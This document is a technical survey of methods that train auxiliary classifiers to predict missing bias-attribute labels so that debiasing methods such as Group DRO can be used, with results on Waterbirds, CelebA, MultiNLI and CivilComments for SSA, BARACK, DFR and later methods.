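# Auxiliary classifiers that predict missing bias labels for debiasing

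## Debiasing methods and the bias labels they need

Debiasing an image classifier means training it so that its predictions do not depend on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the training images, such as the scenery behind a bird. Many debiasing methods need the value of that feature for every training image, but datasets seldom record it. An auxiliary classifier, called the *bias predictor*, can estimate the missing values, which the debiasing method then uses as if people had supplied them. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are and which images are mislabeled.

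*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) introduced Biased-MNIST, a dataset that shows the underlying problem in a simple form. It modifies MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by assigning each of the ten digits its own background colour. A training image gets its digit's colour with high probability and one of the other nine otherwise. The test images pair colours and digits at random, so only the digit's shape helps classify them.

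*FLAC* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) reports results on this dataset for ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over the training set without correcting for bias. When 99% of training digits have the colour assigned to their class, the classifier scores 90.8% on the unbiased test images. The score falls to 79.5% at 99.5%, 62.5% at 99.7% and 11.8% at 99.9%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number of images that contradict the colour rule from about 600 to about 60.

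The usual test, on images with the same colour pattern as the training set, would not reveal the failure. Ordinary training scored 100% on such images at every setting in Bahng and colleagues' experiments. Their unbiased scores agree with those of Sarridis and colleagues at both ends of the range but not in the middle. At the 99.7% setting, the scores are 33.4% and 62.5% respectively, with nearly the same network. Scores seem to depend heavily on training details at settings where a classifier's accuracy collapses, so comparisons between methods are safest within a single paper's table.

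A correlation between the label and a misleading cue harms a classifier only when the misleading cue is easier to learn than the intended one. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a coloured version of MNIST in which 99% of the images followed a pattern linking digit to colour. A classifier trained to predict the digit scored 50.3% on unbiased test data, against 96.4% for one trained on unbiased images. When the classifier was instead trained to predict the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, it scored 99.97%, almost no loss in accuracy. Nam and colleagues also found that the classifier first fits the images that follow the colour pattern, while its loss on the exceptions initially rises. Several bias predictors exploit that delay.

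### Terms, and two benchmarks

The *target label* is what the final classifier should predict, here the digit. The *bias attribute* is a feature that correlates with the target label in the training data but that the classifier should not rely on, here the background colour. Papers also call it a spurious, protected or sensitive attribute, or the environment. A *bias label* records the value of the bias attribute for one image. An image is *bias-aligned* if a rule that looks only at the bias attribute would classify it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* otherwise. A *group* is all the images that share a target label and a bias attribute value, so Biased-MNIST has a hundred groups, ten of them bias-aligned.

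Most of the work on missing bias labels reports results on two datasets with only four groups each. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The second benchmark uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the target label and gender as the bias attribute. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group:

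| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
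| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In the CelebA training set, gender predicts hair color much better for men than for women. About 98% of the men are not blond, while only about a quarter of the women are blond. The shortcut of labeling every man "not blond" therefore misclassifies only one group, the 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training images.

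Average accuracy hides such a loss almost completely, so this literature reports *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. With ordinary training to convergence, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Worst-group accuracy is imprecise on CelebA because the test set contains only 180 blond men, so one image moves the score by more than half a point. The standard error at around 89% is 2.3 points, so a gap of a point or two between two CelebA results is weak evidence of a real difference.

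### What a debiasing method does with bias labels

Bias labels let the training procedure find the groups and treat them differently. Reweighting weights each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so the 56 waterbirds on land have the same total weight as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Other methods add a penalty based on the features the network learns. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) average the feature vectors of each group and penalise the final layer for relying on the difference between the averages of groups that have the same target label but different values of the bias attribute.

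Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is the method that most of the bias predictors in this field feed. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, the version that Sagawa and colleagues made standard minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

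Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss on one image $x_i$ with target label $y_i$, $g_i$ is the image's group, and $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. Computing the inner average requires the bias label, because $g_i$ depends on it.

Training on the single worst group at each step proved unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give every group a weight $q_g$ instead, with the weights summing to one. Each step adjusts the weights and then the model. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, write the weight update as

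$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,\exp(\eta_q L_g)}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,\exp(\eta_q L_{g'})}$$

where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights move. The model then takes an ordinary gradient step in which each image's contribution scales with the weight of its group. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, one with a loss of 2.0 and the other with 0.1, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. After one update the first group's weight is 0.55. After ten updates at the same losses it is 0.87. In practice the losses do not stay put: extra weight pushes the model to do better on the struggling group, its loss falls, and the weight stops growing. The whole procedure adds less than 5% to training time.

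Group DRO needs strong regularisation because a large network can fit every training image perfectly, and once all the training losses are near zero, there is little difference between groups for it to correct. Trained to convergence with standard settings on CelebA, it reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy, the same as ordinary training. A heavy penalty on large parameters or a very early stop keeps the network from memorising the training images. With the heavy penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, against 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. Because small groups overfit more, Sagawa and colleagues then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. With this term, a mistaken bias label can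 do harm both by putting an image in the wrong group and by misstating the group's size.

After a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for Group DRO; on CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Other implementations have produced smaller gains. In the benchmark figures that Park and colleagues reproduce, Group DRO reaches 78.6% on Waterbirds, only 9.5 points above ordinary training, though its 89.0% on CelebA is nearly the same as in Sagawa and colleagues' results. Bartelds and colleagues describe another problem with Group DRO in speech recognition, where the groups are languages. If one group's loss stays high because its examples are inherently harder or longer, that group can draw weight away from all the others.

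### Why the labels are missing

Labelling the bias attribute means a second pass over the whole training set, which has 162,770 images in CelebA. *Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues) calls the work laborious and expensive, and notes that it requires annotators who understand the bias. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that labelling each image this way probably also costs more than ordinary labelling, since a person must judge both whether the animal is a cow or a camel and whether it stands on grass or sand. Some images have no clear bias label, such as the Waterbirds pictures in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) whose backgrounds contain both land and water.

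Bias labels may be unavailable for privacy reasons even when there is money to collect them. When the bias attribute is gender, race or religion, an organisation may have good reason, or a legal duty, not to store it with each person's photograph, and the people photographed may not want to disclose it.

Some biases have no labels because nobody has listed them. Bahng and colleagues give the example of texture, which image classifiers rely on even though no one can list all possible textures and sort images into them. Other shortcuts are discovered only after a model has failed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital. No annotator would have thought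 to record either beforehand. They also tried an automated substitute for annotation, which clusters heat maps of the pixels behind each decision, and found that it struggled with complex features and very small groups.

### The two-stage recipe

The rest of the field builds on a two-stage recipe that replaces the missing bias labels with predicted ones. In the first stage, a bias predictor estimates the bias attribute of each training image $x$. The estimate $\hat{a}(x)$ is called a *pseudo-label* because it serves as a label. In the second stage, the pseudo-label and the target label $y$, which the dataset already has, form a predicted group $(y, \hat{a}(x))$, and a method such as Group DRO trains the final classifier on these groups. The final classifier never receives the bias attribute as an input, so the predictor is needed only during training.

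Sagawa and colleagues ran an early test of whether Group DRO works with inexact groups. On CelebA, they withheld gender and gave the method a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses and smiling, which split the images into 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four real groups was 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training and 86.7% with the true gender labels, so the substitute attributes recovered most of the benefit. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Waterbirds with no bias labels at any stage. Kumar alters the inputs of a fully trained classifier, treats the images whose predictions flip as the likely bias-conflicting ones, and uses them to rebalance the training set. Worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

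Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a bias predictor because the groups that matter are tiny. Better measures are *recall*, the share of a group's true members that the predictor finds, and *precision*, the share of the images it assigns to the group that belong there. A background predictor for Waterbirds that is right 95% of the time on every group would find about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a recall of 95%. It would also assign 5% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, another 53 images, to that group. Its precision would be only about 50%, and Group DRO would give the misassigned images the same extra weight as the real members.

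A bias-label predictor can be trained on a small set of images with bias labels, as in *Spread Spurious Attribute*. It can also be trained on a different dataset that records the attribute, so that a gender classifier trained on one collection of faces can label another. FLAC uses such a predictor when the attribute has clear categories. The predictor can also come from the biased training data itself. A classifier that has learned colour in place of digits already detects colour to some extent, and either its internal features or its mistakes can identify the bias-conflicting images. Researchers can make such a model rely more on the bias through its loss function or, as Bahng and colleagues did, by limiting it to small patches of the image, so that it can use little besides texture. This method depends on a strong bias. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) finds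 on Biased-MNIST that pseudo-labels from a biased model are accurate when colour and digit are strongly linked, but notes that when the link is weak, the model's features may follow the digit instead. Finally, a vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, can label an attribute from a description in words.

Using labelled images, outside datasets or vision-language models requires somebody to have named the bias first. Methods that get their bias information from the biased classifier do not require this, though many of them use bias labels elsewhere. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts debiasing methods by whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all. Most methods that build on Learning from Failure need them only for validation. Those labels matter more than they may seem to, because Nam, Kim and colleagues stress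 that the results of such methods are very sensitive to the settings the labels help to choose, and because the Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

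## Training the predictor on a small labelled subset: Spread Spurious Attribute

Learning from Failure and similar methods use a small set of images with bias labels, usually the validation set, only to choose training settings. In *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA), Nam, Kim and colleagues studied how much more they could gain by training a bias predictor on those labels. SSA's first stage trains the predictor on the labelled images together with the unlabelled training set, and its second stage is Group DRO. *BARACK* (2022), a concurrent method, has the same two stages.

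### How the predictor learns from both sets

SSA needs a labelled set, where every image has a target label and a bias label, and a much larger unlabelled set, where images have only the target label. The experiments use each dataset's validation split as the labelled set and its training split as the unlabelled set. Waterbirds has 1,199 labelled and 4,795 unlabelled images, and CelebA has 19,867 labelled and 162,770 unlabelled images. For images, the predictor has the same architecture as the final classifier, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

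Spread Spurious Attribute trains the predictor on half of the labelled images and tunes it on the other half to maximise the accuracy of its bias predictions in the group where that accuracy is lowest.

On a labelled image $x$ with bias label $a$, the predictor minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, written CE below, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. An unlabelled image has no correct answer on file, so SSA uses the predictor's own best guess, $\hat a(x)$, as long as the predictor is confident enough in it:

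$$\ell_{\text{sup}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),\,a\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{unsup}} = \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_{a}\hat p(a\mid x)\ge\tau\Big\}\cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),\,\hat a(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat p(a\mid x)$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the value $a$, and $\tau$ is the confidence threshold. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The total loss is the average of $\ell_{\text{sup}}$ over labelled images plus the average of $\ell_{\text{unsup}}$ over unlabelled ones.

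If the threshold is 95% and the predictor gives an unlabelled portrait a 97% probability of showing a man, the portrait becomes a training example labelled "man". At 80% it is not used for training yet, though it may pass the threshold later. This technique, pseudo-labelling, comes from semi-supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. It can help because a confidently recognised portrait also shows features that the few labelled portraits lacked, and learning these features makes the predictor more confident about other images.

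If the predictor is confident but wrong about an image, training on that guess makes it more confident in the mistake. Nam and colleagues therefore split the unlabelled set into three equal parts and train three predictors. Each one learns from the labelled training half and two of the parts, then labels the remaining part, so no image gets its final pseudo-label from a predictor that has trained on its own guess about that image. Holding out one image at a time would be ideal, but on CelebA it would require training 162,770 predictors.

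On CelebA, with a tenth of the validation set as labelled data, the split raised the predictor's recall for blond men from 76.3% to 83.6%. On Waterbirds the effect was negligible or mixed, with recall changing by less than two points in every group. The split also adds computing time. On one graphics card, the three Waterbirds predictors took three hours each, nine in total, while the Group DRO run that followed took 2.3 hours. On CelebA the three predictors took six hours and Group DRO took twelve.

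### Why one threshold favours the large groups

With a single threshold for all groups, the predictor becomes confident about the common groups first, because they supply most of the examples in each training step. Once its confidence on their images passes the threshold, those images add to the loss, which makes the predictor more confident about similar images. The rare group contributes few examples, so the predictor's confidence on it falls further behind.

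Nam and colleagues counted the images in a CelebA run that used only 5% of the validation set. The last two columns below group the images by target label and predicted gender.

| Group | Labelled images in training | Unlabelled images in training | Used with one threshold | Used with group-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not blond | 213 | 47,750 | 45,897 | 501 |
| Man, not blond | 206 | 44,617 | 43,201 | 528 |
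| Blond woman | 71 | 15,240 | 15,344 | 681 |
| Blond man | 4 | 906 | 712 | 716 |

Under one threshold, about 105,000 images passed and only 712 of them, or 0.68%, counted as blond men, whose true share is 0.83%. Part of the shortfall comes from blond men whom the predictor took for women. About a hundred more images passed as blond women than there are blond women in the set, and the extra images must be of men because hair colour comes from the true target label.

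SSA's remedy is to give each group its own threshold. It finds the group with the fewest labelled training images, $g_{\min}$, and fixes that group's threshold at 0.95. It then sets the threshold $\tau_g$ of every other group to the smallest value for which

$$|L(g)| + |U(g,\tau_g)| \;\le\; |L(g_{\min})| + |U(g_{\min},\tau_{g_{\min}})|$$

where $L(g)$ is the set of labelled training images in group $g$, and $U(g,\tau_g)$ is the set of unlabelled images that the predictor currently places in $g$ with confidence of at least $\tau_g$. The rarest group thus caps how many images any group may contribute, and a common group fills its quota with its most confidently predicted images. SSA recomputes the thresholds at every training step, as confidence rises.

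In the CelebA run, the cap reduced each group to between 501 and 716 images. Blond men made up 0.68% of the images before the cap and 29.5% of the roughly 2,400 that remained. The rule makes the groups more balanced by discarding about 98% of the confident pseudo-labels. The number of blond men above the 0.95 confidence threshold was 712 with or without the cap.

Nam and colleagues also tested group-wise thresholds on a task with no bias attribute, classifying CIFAR-10 images when the labelled set has very uneven class sizes. With 500 labelled images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest, the thresholds gave 86.1% balanced accuracy. FixMatch, a standard pseudo-labelling method with one threshold, gave 65.6%, and the better of two methods designed for uneven classes gave 77.4%. The comparison somewhat favours SSA's rule, because the unlabelled images were evenly spread over the classes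 and those two methods are not designed for that.

### How many of each group the predictor finds

An ablation, which tests a method with parts removed, compares the predictor's recall on each CelebA group across three versions. The simplest trains on the labelled images alone. The second adds pseudo-labelling with a single threshold, and the full version replaces that threshold with group-wise ones.

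| Labelled data | Predictor training | Woman, not blond | Man, not blond | Blond woman | Blond man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of validation set | Labelled images only | 90.2% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 70.4% |
| | One threshold | 94.2% | 95.5% | 98.8% | 76.4% |
| | Group-wise thresholds | 89.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 83.6% |
| 5% of validation set | Labelled images only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
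| | One threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| | Group-wise thresholds | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

Plain pseudo-labelling helps every group when the labelled set is large enough. With 5% of the validation set, the predictor's labelled training data includes only four blond men. Adding more than 100,000 pseudo-labelled images then lowers recall for blond men from 68.7% to 67.8% and raises it for every other group. The 0.9-point drop could be chance, but the extra data did not improve recall for blond men, the group that is most important to identify for Group DRO.

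The group-wise thresholds raise recall for blond men by seven to eight points but lower it for the other groups. Recall for women who are not blond falls from 92.2% to 83.3% in the 5% run. This tradeoff is deliberate, since the thresholds are tuned for the worst group's accuracy, but each image missed from a large group is wrongly added to another group. On Waterbirds with 5% of the labels, the predictor's recall was lowest for the largest group, landbirds on land, at 85.1%. That puts about 520 of them in the predicted landbird-on-water group, where only 184 images belong.

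### The final classifier

Once the predictors are trained, SSA gives a pseudo-label to every training image, with no confidence threshold. Leaving out the uncertain images would shrink the training set and probably remove many of the rare ones. But without a threshold, a guess at 51% confidence counts as much as one at 99%, and Ghosal and Li developed PG-DRO in response to this drawback.

Group DRO then trains the final classifier on the predicted groups. The labelled set plays no direct part in fitting this classifier, but all of it, including the half that trained the predictor, helps to choose the settings and the best version of the model. These are the worst-group accuracies that Nam and colleagues published in 2022:

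| Method | Bias labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation set, for tuning | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| SSA | 5% of validation set | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| SSA | Validation set | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

The last two datasets contain text, and the predictor and classifier for them are BERT, a pretrained language model. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The bias attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "no" or "never", which tends to accompany contradictions. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that only 1,521 of the 68,897 sentence pairs in the "follows" class contain one. The task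 in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. For training, the bias attribute is whether the comment mentions any of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, while the evaluation treats each identity separately.

SSA roughly matches Group DRO trained with all the true bias labels on all four datasets. It scores 1.3 points higher on CelebA, but this difference is within the spread between runs, so it is not evidence that predicted labels are better than true ones. Average accuracy falls by as much as expected with Group DRO. On Waterbirds it was 92.2%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training.

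On Waterbirds, SSA closes either 98.8% or about 87% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO with true labels, depending on which Group DRO score is used. Nam and colleagues calculated the higher figure from their own Group DRO run, which scored 89.2%. They took their ordinary-training score from *Just Train Twice* (2021), which reports 91.4% for Group DRO, the same as Sagawa and colleagues found. Using 91.4% gives the lower figure.

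The text results are less informative about the predictor than the image results. A search for a few words would find the MultiNLI bias attribute without machine learning. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) see no obvious spurious correlation in CivilComments, only very uneven group sizes. Much of the improvement on that dataset may come from giving the scarce toxic comments more weight, which requires no bias labels.

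SSA's pseudo-labels also worked with a different second stage, Correct-N-Contrast (CnC). CnC trains the classifier to give similar features to images that share a target label but differ in the bias attribute, and dissimilar features to images that share the attribute but differ in the target label. With the pseudo-labels, CnC reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 87.6% on CelebA, compared with 90.0% and 87.4% with the true attribute labels.

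### With fewer labels

Nam and colleagues repeated the image experiments with smaller parts of the validation set. These are the worst-group accuracies of the final classifier:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 87.1% | 86.7% |

The results change little until the last row of the table. In the 10% run on Waterbirds, the predictor was trained on 58 labelled images, six of them from the rarest group. Tuning it used a similar number, so an annotator would have had to label about 120 images.

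That result is partly due to how Waterbirds was made. Each bird type appears equally often on land and water in its validation set, so waterbirds on land make up 11% of that set but only 1.2% of the training set. If the 58 images had been drawn at random from the training set, they would have included fewer than one waterbird on land on average. CelebA is a fairer test because blond men are just as rare in its validation set as in its training set. In the 5% run, the 993 labelled portraits included eight blond men, four used to train the predictor and four to tune it. The predictor missed a quarter of the blond men in the training set, but the classifier still reached 86.7%, nearly forty points above ordinary training.

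Such small labelled sets probably suffice because a bias attribute that misleads a classifier is, almost by definition, easy to learn. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) makes this argument and tests it on CelebA with a gender predictor trained on shrinking fractions of the training set. The predictor was right on 98.4% of test images when trained with every gender label, 95.8% with 1% of the labels, and 92.6% with 0.1%, about 160 images. Unlike SSA, this method uses its predictor at test time. An ordinary classifier scores each portrait, and the method then rescales the scores by factors chosen separately for predicted men and predicted women. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with the best gender predictor and 88.4% with the weakest. However, the gender accuracies are averages over all the test images, and accuracy can be much lower for a small group,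 as SSA's figures for blond men show.

### Later methods with the same labels

SSA uses the validation labels to label the training set. Those labels can also be used to train part of the classifier directly, without a bias predictor. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) does this with deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with one fitted to a subset of the validation images that has equal numbers from each group. The idea is that ordinary training already produces features for both the bird and the background, and only the last layer relies too much on the background.

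Qiao and colleagues argue that this confines the most important part of the training to a small labelled set. Their method, GSR, instead uses the labelled images to weight each image in a held-out part of the training set when refitting the last layer. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to fitting the last layer on the validation set, but first trains the network to behave consistently across two halves of the training data, one of which contains most of the bias-conflicting images. It then refits several saved versions of the network and compares them.

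POTER, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), gives more weight to training images whose features more closely match those of bias-conflicting validation images with the same target label. All these methods use the same bias labels as SSA. The table gives the worst-group accuracy each paper reports for its own method.

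| Method | Year | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 2022 | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 2022 | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| GSR | 2025 | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| ProME | 2026 | 93.1% | 89.3% | – | 78.7% |
| POTER | 2026 | 90.9% | 90.4% | – | 71.0% |

SSA still matches the best methods on CelebA, where it scores within a point of POTER and the standard deviation across SSA's runs is 1.3. Later methods beat it by four points on Waterbirds and nearly nine on CivilComments. The papers differ in training details, so small gaps in the table mean little.

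The Waterbirds gap probably comes more from the dataset than from any flaw in the pseudo-labels. DFR trains on the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set, while SSA's final classifier has only the 56 in the training set, however well the predictor labels them. On CelebA the training set has more images of the smallest group, with 1,387 blond men compared with 182 in the validation set. Wang and colleagues measured the effect by refitting the last layer of the same networks on group-balanced data from either the validation set or the training set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5% with validation images and 73.8% with training images, and on CelebA it was 89.4% and 87.6%. The network had already fitted the training images, which may account for part of the difference. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) likewise finds that refitting the last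 layer does not beat ordinary training when the held-out images have the same mix of groups as the training set.

DFR also takes much less compute, since it needs one ordinary training run and a linear model on top. If the validation set already has many examples from the rare groups, a bias predictor seems to add little. A predictor is most useful when the training set, like CelebA's, contains many rare-group images that nobody has identified.

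SSA trains its final classifier with Group DRO, so it probably shares that method's sensitivity to wrong target labels, which does not show up on the standard benchmarks. In the POTER experiments, replacing 30% of the Waterbirds target labels with wrong ones reduced the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO with true bias labels from 90.6% to 52.2%. Images with a wrong target label keep a high loss, so Group DRO gives their groups more weight. POTER, which does not use the loss to set its weights, still reached 85.3%. The experiments did not include SSA.

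### What SSA still needs

SSA works only if someone has already identified the bias attribute, so it would not have helped with an unnoticed shortcut like the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

SSA also needs labelled examples of every group, including the rarest. The smallest labelled group sets the thresholds for all the others, and both tuning steps depend on the worst group's accuracy, which can't be measured if a group has no labelled images. The predictor might still work on such a group, because it learns to recognise men in general and could extend what it learned from dark-haired men to blond ones, but nobody could check whether it had. A random sample of a thousand CelebA portraits contains about eight blond men, and the number of labels required grows as the rarest group shrinks. An annotator could save much of the work by starting with the blond portraits, since about one in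 seventeen shows a man.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) gives some idea of how much the labelled examples help. Its method, GIC, trains a bias predictor without bias labels, using a second dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions. The predictor is trained to find an attribute that correlates with the target label in the training set but relates to it differently in the second dataset. With the validation set as the second dataset, GIC's worst-group accuracy was 86.3% on Waterbirds, 2.7 points below SSA's, and 89.4% on CelebA, about the same as SSA's. On CivilComments it was 72.5%, 2.6 points above SSA's. GIC still used bias labels to decide when to stop training. POTER also needs labelled examples, and its paper describes validation sets that lack a whole group as "an open challenge".

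## How prediction errors reach the final model: BARACK and later tests

SSA's predictor makes many mistakes, but they have little visible effect on its final classifier. *BARACK*, concurrent work by Nimit Sohoni, Maziar Sanjabi and colleagues, includes a theorem on how much harm prediction errors can do and experiments that measure it.

### A predictor that uses the target label

BARACK's basic version trains its predictor only on images with bias labels, without SSA's step of learning from confident guesses on unlabelled ones. In the standard setting, Sohoni and colleagues use 32 labelled images per group to train the predictor and another 32 per group to choose settings, which makes 256 labelled portraits on CelebA. Collecting them means looking through many more than 256 portraits, because an annotator would have to check about 1,100 blond portraits to find the 64 men. The second stage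 runs Group DRO on the target task, with true groups for the labelled images and predicted groups for the rest.

SSA predicts the bias attribute alone and combines it with the known target label. BARACK predicts the group directly, so on CelebA it has four possible answers. The target label, hair colour, rules out two of them. The predictor takes this label as an input. For each group, it adds to the network's score the log-probability of that group among labelled images with the same target label. A group with the wrong target label has probability zero and is excluded. The other two groups get equal additions because the experiments label the same number of images in each, so the choice between them depends only on the image.

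When the predictor did not receive the target label as an input, the final model's worst-group accuracy fell on all four test datasets, often by ten points or more. The predictor's accuracy on its own worst group fell by up to 20 points, enough to explain most of the final model's drop on most datasets. The exception was U-CIFAR10, where the predictor lost only one to five points but the final model lost eight to eleven. The task in this dataset is to classify pictures as animals or vehicles, and the groups are ten kinds of object, with airplanes cut to 5% of their usual number. One possible reason for the larger drop is that, without the target label, the predictor can put birds in the airplane group as well as other vehicles, and a bird that looks like an airplane is also hard for the final classifier.

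### Predictor accuracy beside final accuracy

Sohoni and colleagues tested one more dataset of this type, U-MNIST, in which the task is to tell digits below five from the rest. The groups are the ten digits, and the training set keeps only 5% of the eights. U-MNIST and U-CIFAR10 are difficult because they have a rare group, and neither has a misleading cue. The table lists the predictor's accuracy and the final model's worst-group accuracy, with 32 labelled training images per group.

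| Dataset | Predictor, average | Predictor, worst group | Ordinary training | BARACK | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.1% | 91.5% | 60.6% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| CelebA | 89.4% | 85.9% | 39.7% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| U-MNIST | 94.6% | 87.7% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| U-CIFAR10 | 83.5% | 67.9% | 88.4% | 94.5% | 97.0% |

The weakest predictor, on U-CIFAR10, mislabels nearly a third of its worst group, and the final model scores 2.5 points below Group DRO trained with true labels. The predictor on CelebA is better, but the gap is larger, at 5.5 points, which is about twice the standard deviation across runs.

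The Waterbirds row is weaker evidence than it looks, because 32 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the rarest group in the training set, had true labels in this setting. More than half of that group was therefore labelled correctly regardless of what the predictor did with the other 24. On CelebA, only 32 of the 1,387 blond men had true labels.

A second experiment on U-CIFAR10 changed how the predictor was trained while keeping the labelled images fixed at eight per group. The predictor's worst-group accuracy was 42.9% when trained on those images alone and 83.7% when trained with FixMatch, the pseudo-labelling method also used as a baseline for SSA. The final model's worst-group accuracy rose by only 3.6 points, from 90.4% to 94.0%.

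Training with even poor predictions of the missing labels works much better than discarding the unlabelled images. With eight labelled images per group on CelebA, Group DRO trained on those 32 images alone reached 56.9% worst-group accuracy, while BARACK, which also used the unlabelled images, reached 81.1%. With 32 per group, Group DRO reached 76.6% and BARACK 83.8%. Doubling the labels to 64 per group raised BARACK's accuracy only to 84.3%.

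### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in the paper bounds the final model's worst-group loss, written $\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}^{*}_{\text{robust}}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{*}_{\text{robust}}$ is the lowest worst-group loss any model of the same type could achieve, $r$ is an upper limit on the predictor's error rate in every group, $q$ is the rarest group's share of the data, and $n$ is the number of training images. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and the bound holds with high probability. The first term accounts for the effect of wrong bias labels, and the second covers ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the training set grows.

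The division by $q$ appears because a small error rate in a large group can swamp a small group with misassigned examples. The Waterbirds background predictor, for example, was right 95% of the time but had a precision of only about 50%. The proof limits the share of misassigned examples in a group to $r/(q(1-r))$ and allows their losses to lie anywhere between zero and the maximum. Finally, if a method misjudges each group's loss by at most $\varepsilon$, the model it picks is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one.

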